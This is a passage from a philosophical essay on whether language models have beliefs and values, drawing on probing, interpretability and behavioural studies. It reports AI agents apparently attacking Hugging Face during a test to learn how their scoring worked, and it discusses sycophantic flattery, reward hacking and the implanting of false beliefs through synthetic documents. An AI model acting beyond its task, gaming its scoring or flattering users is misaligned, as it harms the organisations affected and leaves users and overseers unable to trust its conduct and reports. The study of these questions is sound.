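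The third complication is an argument by the philosopher Raphaël Millière, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarise. He argues that current methods of alignment, the training meant to make models behave well, produce only shallow dispositions. A model learns tendencies that depend on the prompt, but does not learn to deliberate about which norm matters more when two conflict. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all influence an agent at once, without a clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if an agent's apparent goals are such a patchwork, the interpretationist case for its having desires is weaker.

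Of the three complications, this one matters most for the agents of 2026, because better memory and longer tasks do not remove it. But an agent can hold its norms loosely and still pursue a goal with great persistence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their abilities. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra recalls assuming that the agents wanted to steal the answers, before helping with METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents turned out to have another way to get the answers already, and their written reasoning suggested that most of them wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Either motive would explain an attack, but only the second explains why agents that did not need the answers took part.

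METR had to rely on often unreliable AI tools for much of the reading, so the motives of individual agents are less certain than the general pattern. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined in anyway. We would expect this of their norms if we accept Millière's argument. But it is poor evidence that they lacked coherent desires, because an interpreter who assumed they wanted a passing score would have predicted their behaviour better than one who relied on the rules they could state.

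## Evidence from inside the model

METR read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they attacked Hugging Face. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but it is only output, and Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' explanations of their answers can be false. A model's developers can also inspect every weight in the network and every number it computes, a kind of access nobody has ever had to a human brain.

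### What an interpreter may look at

Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour and surroundings, while Lewis's has all the physical facts about Karl and must "solve for the rest". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) adds a version for computers, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its environment. Lewis did not think anyone could carry out his task in practice, because nobody could know enough about Karl, but we come close to knowing enough about a language model.

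Davidson restricts the evidence to behaviour, but he includes what a speaker would say in situations that never arise. He would therefore have no reason to object if an interpreter studied a model's weights to predict its answer to a question nobody has asked. The disagreement is about cases like Peacocke's body controlled from Mars, which behaves exactly like a person but works differently inside.

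Chalmers wants researchers to build a *thought logging* system, a program that lists another system's propositional attitudes as they change. For the agent that was correcting dates on a booking site, part of the log might read:

The initial goal is for the site to show the right dates. The judgment, held with credence 0.7, is that the time zone setting is wrong. This leads to a second goal, changing the setting, and then to the action of changing it.

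A complete log of a system's attitudes is impossible, because anything that believes the setting is wrong arguably also believes that either the setting is wrong or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones. The entries have to be whole propositions, since the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active whether a system is planning to kill humans or to avoid killing them. They also have to name the attitude, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe there has been one or want one.

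### Block's machine

Some philosophers think the interpreter has to look inside because no amount of behaviour could be enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagines a team of programmers who list every typed conversation that could fit in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

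This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, but his example is also a problem for interpretationism. An interpreter would find Aunt Bertha's opinions consistent and mostly true, so they would attribute beliefs to the machine.

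One reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine, which looks up every answer in a complete list. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, with 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A network with a trillion weights stores only 10¹² numbers, so no language model works this way. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He is right about that, but behaviour can still be evidence, because anything in the actual world that answers arbitrary questions sensibly isn't looking the answers up in a complete list.

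An interpretationist could also say that beliefs do not explain the machine's behaviour well, because a better explanation of the pun is that a programmer wrote it. This gives the answer most people want, but it relies on knowing how the machine works. Block similarly argues that people who would amend the definition of intelligence to exclude machines that need impossibly large lists have agreed with him that internal processing matters. Finally, a follower of Dennett can accept that the machine has beliefs, which is consistent but implausible.

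Interpretationists can accept that internal processing matters without changing their view much. Block would count Martians who behaved like us as intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours. He excludes only certain mechanisms, such as replaying answers from a list. An interpretationist could therefore let behaviour determine what a system believes, and use internal evidence only to exclude systems that replay somebody else's answers.

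### How a probe works

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board, and it learned to produce legal moves. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report that when the researchers left all the games beginning with one of these moves out of the training data, the model played those games just as well. It could not have done so by recalling games it was trained on.

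To find out how the model did this, Li and colleagues used *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activity. The researchers ran the model on many games and recorded its activity, a long list of numbers, at one stage of the calculation. They labelled each record with the true state of a square on the board, and trained the probe to predict the label from the numbers. For a yes-or-no question, a common kind of probe calculates

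> P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is 0. Activity of (1.5, 1) gives a sum of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Activity of (0.2, 1.4) gives −1 and 0.27. The probe never receives the moves themselves, so it can do well only if the activity contains the information. Li and colleagues' probes, which were a little more complicated, were wrong about only 1.7% of squares.

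A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network might not be using it. So the researchers altered the activity until a square that had registered as black registered as white. The model then chose moves that suited a white piece on that square. Chalmers thinks this makes a much stronger case that the model has an attitude about the board.

Reading whole propositions is harder. Chalmers describes a method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues in which one probe finds names in the model's activity, such as Greg, another finds countries, such as Italy, and a third matches names to countries. Together they yield the proposition "Greg lives in Italy". The method works for small invented worlds with a few kinds of fact, but it is still far from logging everything a model thinks.

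### Why a truth signal is not yet a belief

Researchers have also looked for a signal that marks any sentence as true or false. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that picked out true sentences with high accuracy. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then noticed that none of the sentences contained negations, as in "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences. This showed that the probes were detecting something other than truth.

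It is hard to train a probe that detects truth rather than something correlated with it. Researchers need sentences whose truth values they know and the model should have learned. Nearly all such sentences are also easy to check online and accepted by most Westerners, so the probe may pick up one of those properties instead. Collin Burns and colleagues avoided labels by looking for a signal that takes opposite values for a sentence and its negation. But people who accept a sentence usually reject its negation, so a signal for what most Westerners believe could also pass this test. Models may well contain such a signal, because tracking popular opinion helps predict what people write.

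Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree. The failures in this table are simple illustrations:

| Requirement | What the representation must do | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right about things the model should know | A signal for confident wording, equally strong for "Paris is certainly in France" and "Paris is certainly in Peru" |
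| Coherence | Respect logic and stay the same when the wording changes | A signal that marks both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as false |
| Uniformity | Work the same way across subjects | A signal that separates true from false for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | Help determine the model's output | A signal that tracks truth, but whose reversal changes none of the model's answers |

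Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a model asked whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher reverses the model's internal signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that signal. If it still recommends the umbrella, it probably wasn't using the signal.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accuracy and coherence closely resemble the principle of charity. They defend uniformity, which has no counterpart in Davidson, on the practical ground that researchers can't use a signal to discover new beliefs if they need a different method for every subject. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the signal for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability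 (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that later work found two signals, one that works for statements in general and one that depends on whether the statement is negated. Interpretationists need not worry much about this, because we credit people with beliefs about both cities and numbers without checking whether their brains store them in the same way.

Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy over reasonableness because accuracy is easier to test. Lewis's version of charity is closer to reasonableness, since he would attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. The choice matters when somebody deliberately gives a model misleading evidence. For example, a model trained on thousands of documents that repeat the same false claim might reasonably come to believe it.

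### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models misleading evidence of this kind. One of their false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tried three ways to implant such facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters:

- *Prompting*: they put the false fact in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions.
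- *Editing*: they altered the weights directly, with a method that targets individual facts.
- *Synthetic document finetuning*: another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook passages, from a world in which the fact was true. The researchers then trained the model on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They implanted 24 facts, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision in 2022 not to join a new league. Others, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

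To test *generality*, Slocum and colleagues checked whether the model applied the false fact in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Prompted models and models trained on the documents usually did, but edited models mostly did not. Chalmers describes a similar failure in earlier work, in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised tourists to fly to Rome, but did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". By the standard of holism, the edit changed an association rather than a belief.

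To test *robustness*, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to check for errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often stopped asserting the claim. Models trained on the documents usually kept asserting it, and some argued for it to the second model with supporting details from the documents. Longer reasoning did not undo the training either.

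The implausible facts were less secure. The model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case. An interpreter could say that the model relies on the law for calculations and has no settled opinion about whether it is true.

The third test was *internal resemblance*. Slocum and colleagues used probes to compare the implanted claims with statements the model already treated as true or false. Claims learned from documents often resembled genuine knowledge, but claims given in prompts did not, even though the prompted models had applied them in the baking tasks. Probes could also distinguish claims that contradicted basic knowledge from genuine knowledge, even after training on documents.

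For the prompted facts, the internal evidence and the behaviour under pressure support the same conclusion. An interpreter who had only watched a prompted model write oven code would have attributed the wrong belief to it, and either kind of evidence would have corrected her. This agreement is the best available reason to trust such probes, because the researchers could check them against cases where they knew how the model had acquired the claim.

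### Believing whatever the prompt contains

Slocum and colleagues' method requires a new round of training for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a labelled part of its instructions. They trained it on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, and then tested it on new facts. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the instructions as its source. On simple questions about new facts, 9% of responses met this standard before the training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

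The main model was Qwen3-8B, which is small by 2026 standards. When users pushed back, it gave up these facts more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's internal activity with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity partway through the network into the words it would tend to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent in the original model when the instructions contained a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare as they were for true facts.

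The evidence here is less uniform than in *Believe It or Not*. Internally, the model shows no sign of regarding the fact as false, but it does not defend the fact very well in conversation. The two findings are compatible, since people also abandon sincere opinions when someone claims to know better. But an interpreter can learn more about how firmly the model holds the belief from the conversations than from the lens.

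The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. Its scores rose, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that they also became harder to trust, because the model had practised passing a test for belief. An interpreter of a commercial model has the same problem whenever its developers have trained the behaviour she is using as evidence. Internal evidence is most valuable in these cases, provided nobody has trained the model against it too.

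*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used similar tests on a belief about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Training on reward hacking can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers hoped that implanting the belief first would prevent this, but it did not. A belief can therefore affect what a model says about a subject without affecting what it learns from later training.

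### Putting activity into words

A probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect, so an interpreter has to know in advance what to look for. Newer tools produce descriptions in ordinary English, which brings them closer to Chalmers's log. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. One language model describes a model's activity in English, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

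*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this reward can be high even when the description does not match the meaning of the activity, because the reconstruction can still succeed. If the first model writes "a recipe for bread" whenever the activity concerns a lease, and the second model has learned to reconstruct lease activity from those words, the reconstruction will be excellent even though the description is useless. Developers start the training from sensible descriptions and penalise drift away from them, but this mainly keeps the English fluent.

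Accuracy has been a problem in practice. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions include false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make these rarer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a related tool whose descriptions were good enough to pick out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though simple probes were better at classifying the same activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts.

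These tools give a radical interpreter a second set of statements to interpret. Before she can use an oracle's answers as evidence about a model, she has to establish that the oracle's words mean what they appear to mean and that its answers are usually true of the model. She can do this as she would with any informant, by asking about cases where she already knows the answer. The oracle's answers are reports about the model's thoughts, and they need as much checking as the model's own statements.

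Internal evidence can also conflict with what a model says about itself. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites research in which a simple probe predicted whether a model's answers were correct, while the model's written confidence gave almost no information about this. For an interpretationist, whether the probe found the model's credence depends on how the signal affects the model's behavior. If the model looks things up or declines to act when the signal is low, the signal is a better guide to its credence than the number it writes. If the signal doesn't affect what the model does, it is only information that researchers can use.

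### Can internal evidence stand alone?

Friedman and Duede argue that research on a model's internals has to start from behaviour in many different contexts. Their main example is the difference between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some purpose. A barrister may accept her client's story in court without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides what she says and has to be fairly coherent, so a representation of what a model merely accepts could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. We can tell the two apart by changing the context or the stakes. The barrister will defend the story in court but may not rely on it when deciding whether to lend her client money.

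Prompted models in *Believe It or Not* behaved much like the barrister, using the false fact while doing the task and dropping it under challenge. The probes also separated prompted facts from genuine knowledge, which suggests that Friedman and Duede are too pessimistic about what probes can detect. But they are right that the interpretation comes from behaviour. Without the behavioural evidence, researchers would have known that the two kinds of activity differed, but not that one went with a belief and the other with something more like acceptance.

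They borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects by producing an electric field. Scientists had studied their nervous systems using signals that covered the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, the scientists realised that such signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produce much more localised ones. When they tested localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

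A dispute about intentions shows the same difficulty in language models. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it can represent the last word, such as "hat", well before reaching it. A rival word, such as "cat", may also influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this to suggest that the model is not fully committed to "hat", and so lacks a human-like intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people who have decided on a plan often leave room for a second one. The internal finding fits both readings, so to choose between them an interpreter would have to see what the model does when something prevents it from using "hat".

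Cappelen and Dever are more sceptical, arguing that finding a mechanism inside a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. She normally speaks using quick shortcuts, which the module only corrects from time to time. Someone who recorded her brain as she spoke would find the shortcuts and miss the rules, even though she is following the rules. The corrections could even come from a teacher instead of a module in her brain.

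To show that it isn't sufficient, Cappelen and Dever imagine researchers who find the image that most strongly activates one part of a network. The image looks to them like a dog's snout, so they conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the network might be responding only to a pattern of pixels. Cappelen and Dever add that if a pattern in the shape of Argentina lit up in your brain whenever you thought of Aristotle, this would not show that you were thinking about Argentina.

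These are good arguments against reading a mental state directly from a picture of activity, but they are weaker against the Othello experiments, in which researchers changed the activity and the model changed its moves to suit a different board. That result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of what the activity looked like, though it does rely on behaviour, because the moves show that the activity concerned the board. Cappelen and Dever allow that internal findings can support conclusions about thought when combined with further philosophical argument.

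Goldstein and Levinstein approach internal evidence through *representationalism*, a rival to interpretationism that they associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. It holds that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find it easier than interpretationists to determine whether language models have beliefs, because models' behaviour is more limited than humans', while researchers have perfect access to what happens inside models.

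Perfect access to the numbers inside a model is less of an advantage than it seems, because researchers still have to work out what the numbers represent, and the best methods for doing that involve changing them and watching what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves note that unstable behaviour is a problem for representationalists too, since a state that does not guide behaviour steadily may not have the right causal role to count as a belief. There is also more behavioural evidence than in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that models did no long-term planning, because agents now work on one task through hundreds of steps.

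Interpretationists can use the same tools to choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour they have seen so far. For example, the model whose verdict on a tax cut changes from user to user may have one belief and be flattering some users, or it may form a different belief in each conversation. Suppose a probe has proved reliable on many other subjects, including in cases where researchers had instructed a model to lie. If the probe's reading on the tax cut stays the same across conversations, the model probably has one belief and is flattering some users. If the reading changes with the user, the model may believe what it tells each of them.

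## Reading a model's values off its outputs

A probe might show that a model praises a tax cut it thinks is a bad idea, but the probe wouldn't show whether the model wants its users' approval or has some other reason to agree with them. That depends on the model's values, the lasting desires that guide it across many situations, such as a desire to be honest.

Suppose the poem that the chatbot praised is weak, with forced rhymes and a last verse that makes no sense. The chatbot may like the poem, or it may know that it is weak and want the user's approval. It may also be playing a kind critic, who can tell that the poem is weak but sees their role as encouraging a beginner.

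An interpreter can separate these by restarting the chatbot and changing the situation:

| New situation | Likes the poem | Wants approval | Plays a kind critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says a rival wrote the poem and she can't stand it | Praises it | Criticises it | Finds something kind to say |
| An editor, who gives no opinion, asks whether to print this poem or a much better one | Picks this one | Picks the better one | Picks the better one |
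| The author, hoping for a yes, asks if it is good enough to spend her savings on printing it | Says yes | Says yes | Warns her |

These predictions assume that the chatbot is reasonably good at getting what it wants. A chatbot that wanted approval but misjudged what people hoped to hear might praise the rival's poem, and the interpreter would wrongly conclude that it liked the poem.

### Goals and mistakes

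Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is completely general. They were thinking of programs that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent. It uses three terms. The agent's *policy*, π, specifies what it does in every possible situation. Its *reward function*, R, gives a number for how much it values each action in each situation. Its *planner*, p, is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all its biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together account for the behaviour if

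> p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. More observation would not help, because this is true even if the interpreter already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

In a small version of the poem case, the chatbot talks to two people. It praises the poem to the author, who hopes for praise, and criticises it to a reader who dislikes it. All the following accounts produce exactly this behaviour:

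| Goal | Values when talking to the author | Values when talking to the reader | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Praise 1, criticism −1 | Praise −1, criticism 1 | Picks the reply with the highest value |
| Disapproval | Praise −1, criticism 1 | Praise 1, criticism −1 | Picks the reply with the lowest value |
| Nothing | Both 0 | Both 0 | Praises to the author and criticises to the reader, whatever the goal |
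| Honesty about a weak poem | Praise −1, criticism 1 | Praise −1, criticism 1 | Picks the highest value, but mistakes the poem for a good one when the user hopes for praise |

Several sets of credences and desirabilities can fit an ideally rational agent's choices, but they all give the same order of preference. If the interpreter allows for mistakes, even opposite orders can fit the same choices. For example, an agent that seeks approval could prefer it to disapproval, or could prefer disapproval and be mistaken about how to get it.

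Preferring the simplest account does not solve this problem, because it favours the account on which the chatbot wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the account on which the chatbot wants approval is about as simple as the one on which it wants disapproval, since adding two minus signs turns one into the other. The account on which it wants nothing is even simpler. Any account that fits has to contain enough information to generate the whole policy, and this one contains little else. A sensible account needs extra information to specify which replies are mistakes.

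Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, and support this with evidence that people's judgments of rationality vary. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. The result about the short accounts is firmer, though it assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations take little code.

In practice, an interpreter never knows the whole policy, and this helps her a little in choosing between accounts. If she knows only how the chatbot treated these two people, the account on which it wants nothing doesn't predict how it will treat a third. The approval, disapproval and honesty accounts do, but they all make the same prediction.

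Interpretationists can reject the disapproval account, because a chatbot that always achieved the opposite of what it wanted would not be largely rational. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that because we often agree about what someone wants, we must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that we did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, and the principle of charity is a good example. The honesty account is harder to reject, because one bias does not make an agent irrational, and many honest people overrate their friends' poems.

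Looking at how the agent reached its decision may help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she decides to call. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has guessed from his manner that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, yet both explain the call. Someone who could see whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner would know which goal she had. Similarly, a reliable probe for the chatbot's opinion of the poem could show whether the chatbot is aiming for approval or honesty.

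### Charity about values

Davidson applied the principle of charity to values as well as beliefs. In "Mental Events" (1970), he wrote that an interpreter will try to find a speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. His reason is much the same as for beliefs. If a speaker could want anything, any belief could explain any action, and the interpreter couldn't begin to work out what the speaker believes or wants. So if a man puts sand in his kettle every morning, we look for a belief he might hold that would give this a point, such as that sand removes limescale, rather than simply assuming he wants a sandy kettle.

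Charity about beliefs and charity about values can conflict, as they do in the case of the poem. An interpreter who credits the chatbot with seeing that the poem is weak has reason to think it wants approval, while one who credits it with honesty has to conclude that it misjudged the poem. Davidson gave no rule for trading one kind of charity against the other, so the interpreter has to ask which account best fits everything else the chatbot does.

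A more serious problem is that Davidson's method can't show whether a model shares human values. An interpreter who follows it will conclude either that the model's values are largely like hers or that she can't interpret it at all. She assumed the similarity at the start, so her conclusion isn't evidence of it.

One reply is that interpretation can fail, so its success is informative. If a model's values were utterly unlike ours, treating it as sharing them would keep producing wrong predictions. But Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that an interpreter can make any values fit by attributing enough mistakes to the model, so success is informative only if she keeps count of those mistakes. If she has to explain the chatbot's praise for bad poems, bad business plans and bad medical ideas as a series of honest errors, she should stop assuming that it values honesty.

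A better reply is that Davidson required only broad agreement in values. He thought people can disagree about one value only if they share many others. So an interpreter can hold most of a model's values fixed while she tests one of them, such as whether honesty matters more to it than approval. This makes the method usable, but a chatbot could share nearly all its users' values and still put approval above honesty, which would be enough to make its advice unreliable.

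An interpreter can also start from the system's needs, as Dennett would, and may then attribute desires unlike their own. Lewis would ask what we would want if we had the speaker's history. A desire for approval is then a reasonable first guess for an assistant trained on people's ratings. The record of a model's training is therefore part of the evidence about its values.

The record also matters because models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to express values that people approve of. We would expect them to sound as if they shared our values whether they did or not. Quine's field linguist, by contrast, could assume that the people she met had not learned to talk by reading what she had written.

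### Questionnaires

The easiest way to find out what a model values is to ask it, and many researchers have given models questionnaires designed for people. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) used a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire on topics such as autonomy, personal growth and purpose in life. They put each item to a fresh copy of the model and repeated the whole questionnaire 20 times. Then they made changes that should not affect the answers, such as asking for the answer in a block of computer code.

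On a scale from 42 to 294, Claude Opus 4's average score rose from 178 to 204 when it had to use the code block. Claude Sonnet 3.7's rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to judge whether an unrelated dialogue was suitable for a newspaper. None of the four models gave stable scores across all the changes. Within each condition, however, a model's answers were consistent, even though each came from a separate copy of the model and half the items were worded in the opposite direction. The changes moved models from one consistent set of answers to another, which Tagliabue and Dung compare to nudging a radio dial and landing on a different station that comes in just as clearly.

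An interpreter who had used only one format would have found a coherent self-description without learning how easily it changed with the format. She should try several, but even a description that stays the same across all of them is only evidence of what the model says about itself. Tagliabue and Dung found that most other commercial models refused to answer such questions most of the time, which they attribute to training. As they point out, if developers reward a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are not evidence that it has none. The same would be true of the claims of a model rewarded for saying that it suffers.

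Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, object to giving models any questionnaire designed for humans. They doubt that a model's score for extraversion or hedonism means much, because the tests assume a human mind and models' answers differ systematically from people's. Their objection is too sweeping, because some questions, such as whether the chatbot puts honesty above kindness, have answers that yield predictions an interpreter can check.

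### Do models choose what they say they value?

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) ran a check of this kind on seven models. They combined 56 values from a standard psychological theory with settings drawn from 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria. For each combination, they asked each model how far it agreed with the value and, separately, had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. They averaged the results over eight wordings of each question.

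The models' choices contradicted their statements in 14% (GPT-4o) to 19% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) of cases. Shen and colleagues describe the gap as substantial, but they rely mainly on a score that excludes every case in which the model both endorsed a value and acted on it. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.18 out of 1, even though its choices matched its statements 81% of the time. The matching rates, however, make the models look too consistent, because models endorse most values. If a model agreed 75% of the time in each task and its answers in the two tasks were unrelated, they would still match 62.5% of the time.

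Some of the mismatches are also doubtful. In a scenario about religion in the United States, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise fellow believers publicly when it disagreed with them, rather than always support them. Many loyal people would do the same. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, as managers normally do. A charitable interpreter would conclude that the model's idea of loyalty or power differs from the researchers', and would want to see how it applied the idea elsewhere.

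*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles models endorsed with their choices in concrete scenarios. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and had a driverless car swerve into one pedestrian to avoid five. But when swerving would kill two people, it let the car hit the five. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the comparison because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, though it did choose in the concrete scenarios.

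Not all of these differences are inconsistencies. In one test, GPT-4.1 said that people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. It chose the better-looking candidate when playing "Peter" but the higher earner when playing "Kate", although the candidates' looks and incomes were the same in both cases. But the general question was about what people do, so the model's answer expressed a belief about people rather than its own values. In the role-play, it may simply have been using a stereotype to predict what a man and a woman would choose.

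The model justified Kate's choice by appealing to compatibility and never mentioned her sex, the only detail the researchers had changed. An interpreter can therefore trust a model's choices more than its explanations of them, and she can find the real reason for a choice by changing one detail at a time.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the size of the gap between what a model says it values and what it chooses also depends on how researchers ask. So when statements and choices agree across many formats, an interpreter can use what a model says to predict what it will choose in similar cases. When they disagree, she still has to find out why. Suppose the chatbot says it values honesty more than approval, and then praises the weak poem. It may have misdescribed its values, or it may have misjudged the poem and praised it sincerely.

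### Letting a model choose what to read

In the studies by Shen and Gu, models chose between descriptions of actions, whereas Tagliabue and Dung had three Claude models carry out actions. They first asked each model hundreds of times what it would most like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 more often named AI and creativity. They then put each model in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism. The model could move freely between the rooms and answered every letter it read.

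In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the hostile room cost two. In others, the rooms paid coins instead, with 20 for the hostile room and two for the favourite. The table gives the average share of letters that each model read from its favourite room, where 25% would mean no preference:

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Hostile room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
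| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 acted as we would expect from their statements. This is better evidence of a preference than questionnaire answers alone, because the same preference explains both what the models said and where they went. The models are also less likely than usual to have been trying to please someone, since the letters seemed to come from many people with different interests and nobody indicated which room was right.

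The results with coins are harder to interpret. Sonnet 3.7 spent most of its time going in and out of the hostile room and collected 1,150 coins on average, although the coins bought nothing. It may have valued them more than its favourite topics, or it may have assumed that collecting them was the goal. Tagliabue and Dung also charged for entering a room but not for reading, so a model could keep reading in its favourite room at no further charge. With only ten sessions for each condition, an interpreter can say that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 preferred certain topics when little else was at stake, but not how much they would give up for those topics.

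The same method would work for the poem. After the chatbot has praised it, the interpreter could ask the chatbot to choose poems for an anthology from a pile of unsigned ones that includes it, with no author waiting for a reply. If the chatbot leaves the poem out, it probably didn't like it.

### Values in real conversations

Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude's behavior in ordinary use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended on more than facts. A Claude model then listed the values in each reply, counting any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to guide the reply. The resulting list had 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, each in 23% of the conversations, and transparency, in 17%.

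Human reviewers judged that these labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. But a label can fit a reply without identifying the desire behind it. If Claude had called the weak poem lovely, the labelling model might have written "encouragement", which would have fitted on all three interpretations.

The study also repeats the problem about charity in an automated form, because a Claude model judged what Claude values. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be inclined to find helpfulness, but suggest that it may also understand the replies better than another model would. It still found rare cases of values that Anthropic would reject, such as "dominance" and "amorality", some of which probably came from users who had got round Claude's safeguards. This supports the reply that an interpreter who assumes broad agreement can still discover particular differences.

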